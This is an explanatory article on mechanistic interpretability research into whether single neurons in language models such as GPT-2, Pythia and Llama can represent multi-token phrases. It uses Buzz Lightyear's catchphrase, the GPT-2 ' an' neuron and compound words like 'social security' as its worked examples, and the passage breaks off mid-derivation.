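# Whether a single neuron can represent a multi-token phrase, such as a character's catchphrase

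## What it would mean for a neuron to represent a catchphrase

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. In 2023, the winners of a 48-hour hackathon in this field published a post about a single neuron in OpenAI's language model GPT-2 Large that makes the model more likely to write " an". Language models read and write text in units called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A reader commented that the approach suits features that a single token can describe, and wanted to think more about "finding neurons for groups of speech, like a character's catch phrase".

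Researchers appear not to have published any direct search for a catchphrase neuron. They have studied phrases that are shorter or much more common, and whether those results apply to catchphrases depends partly on what "represent" means for a phrase of several tokens.

### How a model reads and writes a phrase

A language model receives text as tokens rather than letters or words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list. GPT-2's list has 50,257 entries, and current models mostly use lists of character chunks produced by algorithms such as byte-pair encoding, according to the tutorial *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025). The space before a word is often part of the token, which is why the GPT-2 neuron's token is " an" and not "an".

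Buzz Lightyear, the toy space ranger in Pixar's *Toy Story* (1995), has the catchphrase "To infinity and beyond!" If a tokenizer keeps the words whole, it splits the line into "To", " infinity", " and", " beyond" and "!". None of these tokens is specific to Buzz. Calculus textbooks often use " infinity", " beyond" appears in phrases like "damaged beyond repair", and " and" is among the most common tokens in English.

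The split also varies with details that a human reader barely notices. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Harvard", which is one token after a space but splits into "Har" and "vard" without it. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) lists six different tokens for the word "piece" in Google's Gemma 2 models, with and without the space and in three styles of capitalization. "TO INFINITY AND BEYOND" may therefore share no tokens with the same words in ordinary type.

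A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, converts the scores into probabilities and selects a token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Buzz's line takes five rounds, which makes the line hard to explain as a whole. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that most methods for tracing a model's computations explain the choice of one specific token. Behaviour that unfolds over several tokens remains hard to summarise.

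Within a round, every token position has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream. It starts as a vector that stands for the token, and each layer of the network adds something to it. A layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The neurons at issue are the units inside the MLP blocks. A neuron with input weights w and bias b reads the residual stream h and computes one number, its activation:

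a = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ is a function that keeps large positive values and moves most of the negative ones close to zero. The neuron then adds a × v to the residual stream, where v is its output vector, a set of weights that doesn't depend on the text. If we ignore the effects of later layers and a rescaling step, the neuron changes a token's logit by a × (v · u), where u is the vector the model uses to score that token.

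A neuron at " beyond" therefore has information about "To infinity and" only if attention has already carried some of it forward, so even a perfect phrase neuron would depend heavily on attention. The neuron's output is also limited, because its activation only scales a vector, v, whose direction is fixed. If v favours " infinity", activity after "To" helps produce the phrase, but activity after " and" promotes " infinity" again when the next word should be " beyond". An output vector could favour all the words at once, but some other part of the model would then have to put them in order. Alternatively, later layers could use v as a signal that Buzz's line is under way and compute the next word themselves.

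### What counts as a feature

Researchers say that neurons represent "features", but they disagree about what a feature is. Gurnee and colleagues mean a property of the input that most humans would recognise. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call features (single neurons, directions in activation space, elements that a separately trained network extracts, and parts of circuits) and attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes "feature" in the sense of the content that a model represents from "feature" in the sense of the vehicle inside the model that carries the content. In those terms, the question is whether a single neuron can be the vehicle for the content "Buzz's catchphrase". The content sense is the useful one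 here because it leaves open what the vehicle is.

Barez and colleagues illustrate a clean case with an imaginary neuron for "blue". Its activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing the activation by hand moves the model's output towards or away from blue things. The last condition matters because a neuron might activate on a word without the rest of the model using that activation.

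One common way to test this is ablation: removing a component's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero, and seeing what gets worse. Gurnee and colleagues ablated neurons that are active on French text. In a model with 70 million parameters, ablating one neuron raised the model's prediction error on French by 8% on average. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the rise was only 0.2%. Perhaps other neurons in the larger model also help predict French. If so, a weak ablation result for a catchphrase neuron would not rule out that the neuron helps predict the catchphrase.

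Few real neurons are as selective as the blue one. A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons and using each neuron for several features. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

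A model could easily have too few neurons to give every phrase its own. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so the four words of Buzz's line make a 4-gram, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ of those. Almost none of them ever occur in text, but the 6.9-billion-parameter model has only about 524,000 neurons, which are also used for much besides stock phrases. Experiments on toy networks, which Gurnee and colleagues summarise, suggest that training gives the most common and important features their own neurons, while rarer features share. Buzz's line is much rarer than the token " an", so a sensible first guess is that a catchphrase like it has to share its neurons, though toy networks are weak evidence about any particular phrase.

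### Recognising, completing and holding the phrase

The blue neuron has one obvious moment to fire. A phrase has several, and the right one depends on which job the neuron does. It might recognise the phrase, firing once the model has read it. It might complete the phrase by pushing the next token. Or it might hold the phrase, staying active while the line is on its way or in progress. Suppose a story has just reached the point where Buzz opens his mouth:

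| Token just read | Recognising | Completing | Holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| opening quotation mark | silent | a neuron for "To" fires | may already be active |
| "To" | silent | a neuron for " infinity" fires | active |
| " infinity" | silent | a neuron for " and" fires | active |
| " and" | silent | a neuron for " beyond" fires | active |
| " beyond" | fires | a neuron for "!" fires | switches off |

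A neuron can't recognise "To infinity and beyond" before the token " beyond", because each position has access only to itself and to earlier positions, and until then the line could still become "To infinity and back". A neuron that recognises the phrase should also stay inactive when " beyond" follows other words.

Some evidence suggests that models assemble a phrase's meaning at its last token. Gomes studied how Gemma 2-2B processes eight English idioms, which resemble catchphrases in that the whole means something the parts do not. For "a piece of cake", Gomes compared the model's internal state after "That was a piece of cake" with its state after "That was easy", and did the same for near misses such as "a slice of cake". By layer 4, the idiom's similarity to "easy" had reached about 0.6 (identical directions would score 1), while the near misses stayed below 0.45. Gomes then swapped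 signals between the idiom and the near misses to find which attention connections produced the gap. In seven of the eight idioms, all the connections that mattered were at the last token, but "a piece of cake" had a single contribution at "of". Gomes's explanation is that earlier processing would be wasted if the idiom never appeared, since "a piece of" may not be followed by "cake".

This partly supports the timing in the recognising column. Gomes traced attention, not MLP neurons. The method also scored every connection by its effect on the model's state at the last token, so it would have missed work at an earlier position that served only to predict the next word. The result bears on when the model computes an idiom's meaning, but is little help with completion.

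A completing neuron has to act one token earlier, at the position where the model predicts the next token. The " an" neuron in GPT-2 works this way. Because its output vector is fixed, a neuron of this kind suits one step of Buzz's line, so the natural arrangement would be a different neuron for each step. How strongly each fires should depend on how much of the line has already appeared. After "To" alone, there is little reason to predict " infinity" unless the story has mentioned a toy astronaut. After "To infinity and", " beyond" is easy to predict. But a neuron that promotes " beyond" at that point may do the same after "above and", in which case it is a neuron for a word that often follows " and" rather than for Buzz's line.

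Another commenter on the 2023 post also raised the idea of holding, and suggested looking for neurons that are active two or three steps before a token appears, as a possible sign of an intention to produce it. In the running example, such a neuron might switch on as Buzz climbs onto the bedpost and stay on until " beyond". It could not produce the phrase by itself, for the reason already given about output vectors, so later layers would have to combine its signal with a record of which words had already appeared. But the neuron might instead be responding to something else that lasts for the length of the line, such as speech inside quotation marks or the topic of children's films.

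Measurements can easily miss these differences. When a feature covers several tokens and nobody knows in advance where the relevant neuron fires, one option Gurnee and colleagues describe is to average each neuron's activation over the whole span. They warn that on French text this cannot separate a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns. On Buzz's line, a neuron with an activation of 5 at " beyond" and zero at the other four tokens would have the same average as a neuron with an activation of 1 at all five, so anyone looking for a catchphrase neuron needs to check the activation at each token.

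### A string of words or a character's mark

So far "the phrase" has meant a string of four words in a particular order. A catchphrase also belongs to a character. Beyoncé's song "Single Ladies" (2008) contains the words "to infinity and beyond" but doesn't mention Buzz Lightyear. *Toy Story 2* has a variant in which Buzz and Woody, the toy cowboy, will be friends "for infinity and beyond". In Spanish the line is "Hasta el infinito y más allá", which has the same speaker and meaning but none of the English words.

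A neuron that represents the exact string "to infinity and beyond" should fire as readily on Beyoncé's lyric as on the film script, but not on the Spanish translation. A neuron that represents the phrase as Buzz Lightyear's catchphrase should fire on the translation and on the variant wording, and its activation should depend on who is speaking. It is less clear whether this second neuron should fire on a film review that quotes the line, since the review contains the words and is about Buzz, but nobody is speaking as Buzz. Researchers would have to decide this before running the experiment, because afterwards they could count either result as a success.

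A looser definition raises the risk of finding a neuron for something else. If a neuron fires on "Star Command" and "space ranger" as well as the catchphrase, it is a neuron for Buzz, and the catchphrase is only one of its triggers. Gurnee and colleagues had this problem with neurons that seemed to pick out the names of athletes in particular sports. Most of them responded to the sport in general, and the hockey neuron looked more like a neuron for Canada.

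A model may also represent the catchphrase well without any single neuron representing it. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a feature for living female soccer players and suggest that a model would probably build it from separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. Buzz's catchphrase could work the same way, with one neuron for the four words and another for Buzz as the speaker. A classifier would then do badly with either neuron alone and well with both. Superposition can produce the same pattern of scores, so the scores alone can't distinguish it from this kind of composition. Checking what else each neuron responds to would help. If the first also responds to Beyoncé's lyric and the second to "Star Command", that would point to composition, whereas responses to German verbs and tax forms would point to superposition.

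## The " an" neuron in GPT-2: a feature that is one token

English speakers choose between "a" and "an" by the sound of the next word, but a language model has to choose before it has written that word. Joseph Miller and Clement Neo, the winners of the 2023 hackathon, investigated how GPT-2 does this. They didn't fully explain it, but they found a neuron that matters a great deal for the last step. Their entry, *We Discovered An Neuron*, describes about the simplest kind of completing neuron possible. It is a useful comparison because a catchphrase lacks most of what made this neuron easy to find and test.

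### Finding the neuron with two fruit trees

Miller and Neo first needed a prompt that GPT-2 would continue with " an", which was surprisingly hard to find. They gave up on the smallest version of the model and moved to GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters and 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. Given the prompt "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...", GPT-2 Large gave " an" a probability of 64%. Without the pear sentence, the model tended towards other continuations, such as "picked up".

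To find out which components were responsible, they used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran the apple prompt (the "clean" run) and saved the activations. They then changed "apple" to "lemon", which makes the model predict " a" instead, and ran this prompt with one component's activation replaced by its saved value from the apple run. If the replacement shifts the model's prediction towards " an", the component carries some of the information that separates the two prompts.

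They measured the lean as a logit difference, D = logit(" an") − logit(" a"), and scored each patch by how much of the gap it closed:

recovery = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

A patch that has no effect has a recovery of 0, and one that fully restores the apple behaviour has a recovery of 1. Suppose, hypothetically, that D is 2 on the apple prompt and −2 on the lemon prompt. A patch that raises D from −2 to 0 has a recovery of 0.5, and the two articles are then equally likely.

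When Miller and Neo patched one MLP block at a time, the blocks in layers 0 and 31 stood out. GPT-2 needs the layer 0 block for almost everything. The attention block in layer 26 also mattered, probably because it brings information about " apple" to the position of " picked". Neurons in the same MLP block don't feed into each other, so Miller and Neo could patch the layer 31 neurons one by one. Patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the logit difference. Patching the whole block recovered 49%, so on this prompt the other 5,119 neurons added nothing on balance.

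What happened to the other half is unclear. When Miller and Neo read the logits after each layer, the first 30 layers moved the model towards " a", and then layer 31 swung it sharply towards " an", so layer 31 looks responsible for the whole change. They suggested that the MLP block in layer 33 might raise the logit for " a" on the lemon prompt, and that patching layer 31 does little to stop this.

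The direction of the copying limits what the 50% can mean. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Testing whether the activation is necessary requires copying in the other direction. Either result applies only to the prompts in the experiment.

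Their made-up example is a phrase, "Nobel Peace Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Copying the neuron's activation into a run on random words makes the model predict "Prize", but copying only the head's output doesn't, because the neuron also needs "Peace". Someone who ran only this kind of patch would find the neuron but miss the head that connects the words. The same applies to neuron 892, whose saved activation already contains the results of 31 layers of processing on the apple prompt.

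Neel Nanda, who also judged the hackathon, found the patching result the most convincing part of the entry. He also thought the summary undersold it. Saying that a neuron "encodes" the word "an" suggests that it fires when the model reads "an", but this neuron fires when the model is about to write it.

### Checking the neuron on ordinary text

One reader asked whether Miller and Neo had tried many small tasks and reported only the one that worked. They replied that this was the first thing they had looked at. They agreed that the patching result covered only one prompt, and said they had therefore also studied the neuron's output weights and its behaviour on a large dataset.

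For the dataset check, they ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. They grouped token positions by the neuron's activation, in steps of 0.2, and calculated how often " an" was the model's top prediction in each group. This share rose somewhat noisily with activation, and above about 10 the top prediction was almost always " an".

GPT-2 made " an" its top prediction only about 1,500 times, though the token occurred about 12,000 times, so in at least 10,500 places the text had " an" and GPT-2 ranked another token higher. The check links the neuron to the model's predictions of " an", which is a narrower claim than linking it to everywhere " an" belongs in English.

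The weight check uses what Miller and Neo call congruence, the dot product of a neuron's output vector and a token's embedding (the vector that represents the token when the model reads it). GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read and score tokens, so congruence is the v · u of the earlier formula, the direct rise in a token's logit per unit of activation. Neuron 892 had a far higher congruence with " an" than any other neuron did. The tokens with the next-highest congruence for this neuron were mostly variants such as " An" and "an".

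Another reader objected that the size of an output vector is partly arbitrary. If a neuron's activations doubled and its output weights halved, its congruence would halve but its effect would stay the same. The reader suggested cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of the vectors. Miller and Neo answered that the dot product is what reaches the logits, but they accepted that a better score might also include the input weights. Congruence alone can mislead, since a neuron with a high score may rarely be very active.

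Congruence makes it possible to search for similar neurons without running any text. Miller and Neo first looked for tokens whose best neuron was well ahead of the second-best. They found a neuron in layer 28 for " though", but its activation was a poor guide to when the model predicted " though", because the neuron also promotes " however". They then required the neuron and the token to be each other's best match. To rank the remaining pairs, they multiplied the neuron's lead over the token's second-best neuron by the token's lead over the neuron's second-best token. The top pair was the token "i" and a neuron in layer 33, and in each of the top five pairs, the neuron's activation closely tracked the model's predictions of the token.

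Five good pairs in a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens don't show that every token has a neuron to itself. Miller and Neo noted that several less congruent neurons might jointly predict a token, that attention heads might predict it without any neuron, and that later layers might cancel a neuron's effect. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found evidence that neurons share tokens. In GPT-2 Medium, clusters of neurons all affect the same tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Some of the neurons promote these tokens and others, mostly in the last layers, suppress them. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the neurons work as an ensemble, each making a slightly different estimate of whether a year comes next. Several neurons can also help predict the word after "an". Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery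 Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, report six that promote words starting with a vowel in that position.

### Where the neuron gets its information

Neuron 892 explains the last step in predicting " an", but not how GPT-2 predicts that the word after it will start with a vowel. In a brief investigation, Miller and Neo found that the residual stream began to align with the neuron's input weights around layer 16, and that no single layer accounted for the change. The input weights also resembled the embedding of " an", so Miller and Neo thought the neuron was at least partly boosting a signal that was already there.

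Newer models seem to predict the noun before they output the article, so even the one-token "an" feature depends on a prediction of a second token. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied three models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters. They found a direction in the token embeddings that separates words starting with a vowel sound from the rest, including nearly all words with misleading spellings, like "hour" and "university". They also trained a linear map to predict the word after the article from the model's state just before the article. In the best layers, the right word was among the map's top five guesses about 90% of the time. When they changed the state along the direction that corresponds to the vowel sound, the models switched articles in about 84–90% of cases.

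Neo continued this work with Cohen and Barez in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), studying which attention heads activate such neurons. They took the 40 most congruent neurons in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large and collected 20 prompts that strongly activated each one. For every prompt, they scored each head by the dot product of its output and the neuron's input weights. They looked for heads that scored highly on some of a neuron's prompts but not on others, and had GPT-4 describe how the two groups of prompts differed.

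Some heads respond differently to phrases that contain the same word. One head activates the neuron for "as" in "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". For a "way" neuron, one head responds to "all the way" but not to "it does not work that way". The neuron for "number" gets input from one head in phrases like "debuted at number one" and from another in "passport number".

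This is probably the most relevant result for catchphrases, because it suggests how a model could complete a phrase without a phrase neuron. The neuron for "way" is a word neuron that several phrases share, and the information about the phrase comes from the head. Buzz's line could work the same way, with a neuron for " beyond" that one head activates after "To infinity and" and other heads activate elsewhere. If we looked only at the neuron, we would see it respond to the catchphrase and to many other things.

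The evidence is modest. Neo and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions by having it use them to predict whether a head would be active on new prompts. The average score was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, so the clear examples come from a much messier set. Removing a head lowered the token's probability more on prompts where the head was active, but the drops were small, perhaps because other heads have the same effect. The study also covered only whole-word tokens and the prompts that activate each neuron most.

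### Why one token is the easy case

A completing neuron suits a single token because its output vector v is fixed. By the earlier formula, its direct effect on the score of a token t is a × (v · u_t), where u_t is the vector that scores t.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, call v · u_t the token's static score, because it doesn't depend on the text. The activation does depend on the text, but at a given position it is the same for every token. For two words of Buzz's line, then,

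Δ_infinity / Δ_beyond = (v · u_infinity) / (v · u_beyond)

and the activation has cancelled out. The neuron's direct pushes on the two words keep the same ratio wherever it fires.

Suppose the static scores are 0.3 for " infinity" and 0.2 for " beyond". An activation of 10 then adds 3 to the logit of " infinity" and 2 to that of " beyond". This helps after "To". But after " and", where the next word should be " beyond", the neuron still raises " infinity" more, and a higher activation widens the gap. Equal scores would remove the bias, but other components would then have to determine the order. They might do so without representing the catchphrase, since "To beyond" is unusual English.

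Negative activations complicate this a little. GPT-2's neurons can barely go below zero, but many newer models have gated MLP blocks, in which a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the residual stream (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*). This product can be strongly negative, which reverses the neuron's effect on every token. A neuron whose output vector points towards " infinity" and away from " beyond" could therefore promote " infinity" after "To" and " beyond" after " and". But a positive activation always gives the largest boost to the token with the highest static score, and a negative activation to the one with the lowest, so one neuron can directly favour only two of the five tokens in Buzz's line this way.

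Indirect effects, through later layers, are the real exception. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) had Qwen-3 models complete sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural answer is "an accountant". They studied features from transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate the MLP blocks using more interpretable parts. Before the article, the 14-billion-parameter model already had active features for "accountant", which fed into features that promote the article. Switching off the "accountant" features made the model worse at choosing "an". The effect was much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so that only the direct effect on the output could change.

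They considered whether the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, which would require no planning. They replied that the models behave similarly when choosing "is" or "are" before a number they have to calculate, and that "is 1" is a much less plausible candidate for being stored as a unit. For a catchphrase, the experiment suggests that a neuron could influence the whole line without directly favouring any of its words. A search based on congruence would miss such a neuron. Neuron 892 was easier to find because it has a large direct effect and only four layers come after it.

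A direct effect is also easier to label. Miller and Neo could find out what neuron 892 promotes by comparing its output vector with every token in the vocabulary and seeing which scored highest. This often fails even for single tokens because, as Avrahamy and colleagues point out, most neurons are polysemantic. Buzz's line has no entry of its own in the vocabulary, so a neuron with high scores for " infinity" and " beyond" might represent the catchphrase or astronomy.

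The articles also make an unusually good contrast. " a" and " an" compete for the same place in a sentence, and swapping one fruit for another changes which is right. Subtracting one logit from the other removes the effect of any component that merely raises both because an article is due. With Buzz's line, an experimenter would need a rival for each word, perhaps " back" for " beyond", and would have to run the test at each position. The choice of corrupted prompt would also matter more. Patching finds components that respond to the speaker if we replace Buzz with Woody, but components that respond to the wording if we replace " infinity" with " eternity". For " an", Miller and Neo had one position to patch and 12,000 occurrences to check against. The same amount of text would contain far fewer occurrences of a film quotation.

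A character's name is closer to a catchphrase than "an" is, and the results for names are mixed. Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, searched Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by reading neurons' input weights as if they were token predictions. The search found a neuron for "dog", and with its activation fixed at a high value, the chat version of the model always talked about dogs when asked for its favourite animal. The same search for "Dumbledore" found a more general neuron for "wizard". With that neuron fixed at a high value, the model named wizards as its favourite characters, but never Dumbledore. Sherlock Holmes did have his own neuron, and Davies suspects this is because Holmes appears more often in the training data. Davies also warns that the method is built for single tokens and has more trouble with concepts like "social security".

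## The phrase "social security" in Pythia: recognising two tokens as one unit

Neuron 892 helps GPT-2 write a token. Recognising a phrase the model has already read is a different task, and it is harder when the phrase has more than one token. "Social security" usually means a system of pensions and benefits, which neither word means alone. A neuron can respond to the phrase at " security" only if attention has brought in information about " social".

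Interpretability researchers call this joining of tokens detokenization, because it undoes some of the tokenizer's splitting. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that do this in Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. They found neurons that seemed to detect phrases like "social security" almost perfectly, but then discovered that the same neurons respond to a great many other things.

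### How attention and the MLP join two tokens

In the simplest design, a neuron computes a logical AND. Let x be 1 if attention has signalled that the previous token was " social", and 0 otherwise. Let y be 1 if the current token is " security", and 0 otherwise. The neuron then computes

a = ReLU(x + y − 1)

where ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The activation is 1 at the end of "social security" and 0 at the end of "social media" or "national security". Gurnee and colleagues offer this as an idealised picture, since the signals in a real model are rarely exactly 0 or 1.

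Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, joins tokens into a word. They took words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole and split them, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". If the model has joined the pieces well, its state at "or" should resemble its state after the single token "poor". They measured this resemblance near the end of the network, on a scale where 1 means that the two states point in the same direction. The split "po" + "or" scored 0.91, but "err" + "or" scored only 0.48.

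These two splits end in the same token, so the difference must come from the information that attention brings from earlier tokens. Busigin and Pinter patched one attention block at a time from the successful run into the failed one, to see which block moved the state towards "poor". Across about 6,400 such pairs, the attention block in layer 1 (the second layer) closed 53% of the gap. They then used pairs that share their first token, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore carries a signal about the earlier token, and the MLP block combines that signal with the token at the current position.

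The intervention also changed the model's predictions. Before the patch, the model's top prediction after a failed split matched its top prediction after the successful split's whole word in 3.5% of cases. Copying the attention output raised this to 27.6%, but copying it from an unrelated word had almost no effect.

Busigin and Pinter also scaled the MLP block's output up and down. The quality of the join changed smoothly, which they take as evidence against a lookup that either finds a match or doesn't. But they scaled the output after the neurons had fired, so we would expect a smooth response even if each neuron switched on sharply. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether any single neuron behaves like the AND above.

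Longer words need more layers because information passes through the middle tokens to reach the last one. Busigin and Pinter replaced the states at the middle positions with states from a failed split that had the same tokens there. The score at the last token fell by up to 9% for three-token words and up to 21% for five-token words, so the middle positions must have been passing on information about the first token.

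They found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested, but the depth varied with the way a model represents word order. Some models use rotary encoding, which lets attention work with the distance between two tokens. Others learn a separate vector for every position in the text. The table gives the first layer at which the state at the last token is enough to close 80% of the gap:

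| Model | Position encoding | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | rotary | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | rotary | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| OPT-6.7B | learned | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 Large | learned | 7 | 13 | 15 |

A likely reason is that rotary encoding makes it easy for an attention head to pick out the previous token, while the other models must first compute which token that is. Busigin and Pinter haven't tested this explanation.

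"Social security" differs from "po" + "or" in that both of its tokens are words in their own right. When Busigin and Pinter ran the attention experiment on ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", it closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. Compound words probably fall somewhere in between, but the study didn't include any.

There is some evidence about names, which tokenizers often split into several tokens. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained simple classifiers to recover nearby tokens from a Llama model's internal state. At the last token of a name, such as " Wars" in "Star Wars", the classifiers' accuracy fell quickly over the early layers, both for the earlier tokens and for the current one. This didn't happen at the other tokens of a name. Feucht and colleagues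 suspect that the model overwrites the parts with a representation of the whole. The classifiers could only detect linearly encoded information, though, so the parts might survive in some other form.

### A search with 21 compound words

Gurnee and colleagues worked at the level of individual neurons. Their main tool was the sparse probe. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a property of the text from a model's activations, and a sparse probe may use only a small number of neurons, k. It computes

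score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ + c

and predicts that the phrase is present if the score is above zero. The a's are activations, and training sets the weights and the constant c. When k is 1, the probe can succeed only if one neuron's activation separates the phrase from everything else in the dataset.

To choose the phrases, Gurnee and colleagues began with the thousand most common two-word sequences in part of the Pile, the text EleutherAI trained Pythia on. They dropped pairs in which either word predicted the other at least 30% of the time, because a neuron that detects only one of the words would do well on those. They then picked 21 pairs whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, including "prime factors", "blood pressure", "living room" and "side effects".

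For each pair XY, the dataset contained 2,000 short passages ending in the pair, 4,000 ending in X followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in Y after a different word. For "social security", the controls would include "social media" and "national security". A neuron that responds to any " security" would fail to distinguish the phrase from "national security", and one that responds to any word after " social" would fail to distinguish it from "social media". The probes used the activations at the last token of each passage.

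Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but when Gurnee and colleagues ran them on a wider range of text, they also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Their main example, neuron 111 in layer 1 of the 70-million-parameter model, responds to "prime factors", "International Coven" (presumably the start of "International Covenant") and many other fragments. In a run on 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to German words starting with "Schönhe", so the top examples reveal little about a neuron like this. Layer 1 is the first layer where a Pythia neuron can detect a phrase, because Pythia's attention and MLP blocks run in parallel within a layer, and the MLP block in layer 0 therefore has information about the current token only.

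The probes did so well because the dataset contained hardly any of the other phrases that might activate the same neuron, although it did include other uses of "social" and "security". The phrase was also far more common in the dataset than in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron always fires on "social security" and also fires on one in every thousand other tokens. With 2,000 passages that contain the phrase and 8,000 that don't, it would produce 8 false positives, and 99.6% of its activations would be correct. If "social security" occurs once per 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, then in 10 million tokens the same neuron would fire 100 times on the phrase and about 10,000 times on other things, so only 1% of its activations would be correct.

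This would be an even bigger problem for Buzz's line, which is much rarer than "social security". Even if a neuron separates "to infinity and beyond" from "to infinity and back", nearly all of its activity could come from something unrelated to *Toy Story*.

### Adding up three unreliable neurons

No single neuron reliably detected "social security", but Gurnee and colleagues found that a small group could. They picked three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security" and mostly don't respond to phrases containing only one of the two words. Each neuron also responds to unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly than to "social security". But when the researchers added the three activations, the total was almost always higher for "social security" than for anything else.

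Some invented numbers show why this works:

| Text | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| "social media" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "national security" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "prime factors" | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| "credit card" | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| "blood pressure" | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

No threshold on neuron A alone separates "social security" from the other phrases, because "prime factors" activates that neuron more. Neurons B and C have the same problem with other phrases. A threshold of 7 on the sum of the three activations classifies every row correctly, because only "social security" activates all three neurons. The method would fail if another phrase strongly activated two of the three, for instance with activations of 5, 5 and 0.

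Sharing neurons like this could let a model recognise far more phrases than it has neurons. Each layer of the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons, so it could recognise 2,048 phrases if each phrase had its own neuron. If each phrase instead had a group of three neurons, and no two groups shared more than one neuron, there would be room for about 700,000 phrases, with each neuron belonging to about 1,000 groups. The real limit is probably far lower, because each neuron in this model has only 512 input weights, and those weights would have to make it activate on its 1,000 phrases and not on any of the others.

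A transformer can also do the addition easily. If the output vectors of A, B and C all have a component in some direction d, the total they add to the residual stream along d is

a_A(v_A · d) + a_B(v_B · d) + a_C(v_C · d)

A neuron in a later layer could respond only when this total is high. It might then respond to "social security" and little else, even though the three neurons it depends on also respond to other text. But such a neuron may be unnecessary, since other components can use the direction d directly.

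It isn't clear that Pythia uses the sum this way. Gurnee and colleagues showed that three neurons contain the information, but they acknowledge that probes offer limited insight into causes. To check whether individual neurons were special, they compared the best 50 neurons in a layer with the best 50 of a set of random mixtures of neurons. The individual neurons predicted the compound words better. Usually one to five neurons stood out for a phrase, followed by a long tail of weaker ones. This suggests that a few neurons hold most of a phrase's representation, although the comparison used the same easy controls as the probes.

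### Why short phrases suit superposition

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the shared neurons as superposition and argue that n-grams are unusually well suited to it, because only one two-token sequence can end at a given position. A token that completes "social security", for example, can't also complete "prime factors". In the invented table, neuron A has an activation of 3 for one phrase and 5 for the other, but it never has to represent both at once.

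Sharing neurons is harder when features can occur together. The model must respond the same way to one feature whether or not a second is present, while still distinguishing both cases from the second feature alone. Neurons are bad at this because their activation keeps rising as their input rises. Experiments on toy networks, which Gurnee and colleagues cite, suggest that networks tend not to share neurons between features that often occur together, but do share them between features that rarely do.

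The last two tokens also either are "social security" or they aren't, whereas identifying a passage as French depends on many small clues. French text can at the same time be about law, contain a quotation or end a sentence. Gurnee and colleagues think these differences explain why they found neurons that seem to be dedicated to French, but only shared neurons for compound words.

The wording of a catchphrase is an n-gram. The speaker's identity is a feature more like French text, because it lasts for many tokens and overlaps with other features. If the Pythia results carry over, a few shared neurons in early layers would represent the wording, and the speaker might have a more dedicated neuron.

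The weights of Pythia's neurons offer some indirect support for superposition. Gurnee and colleagues imagine n phrases as points spaced evenly around a circle of radius α. Each phrase has a detector whose input weights point at it. The detector receives α² from its own phrase and α² cos(2π/n) from the two nearest neighbours. For the detector to output 1 for its own phrase and 0 for every other, the radius and the bias b must satisfy

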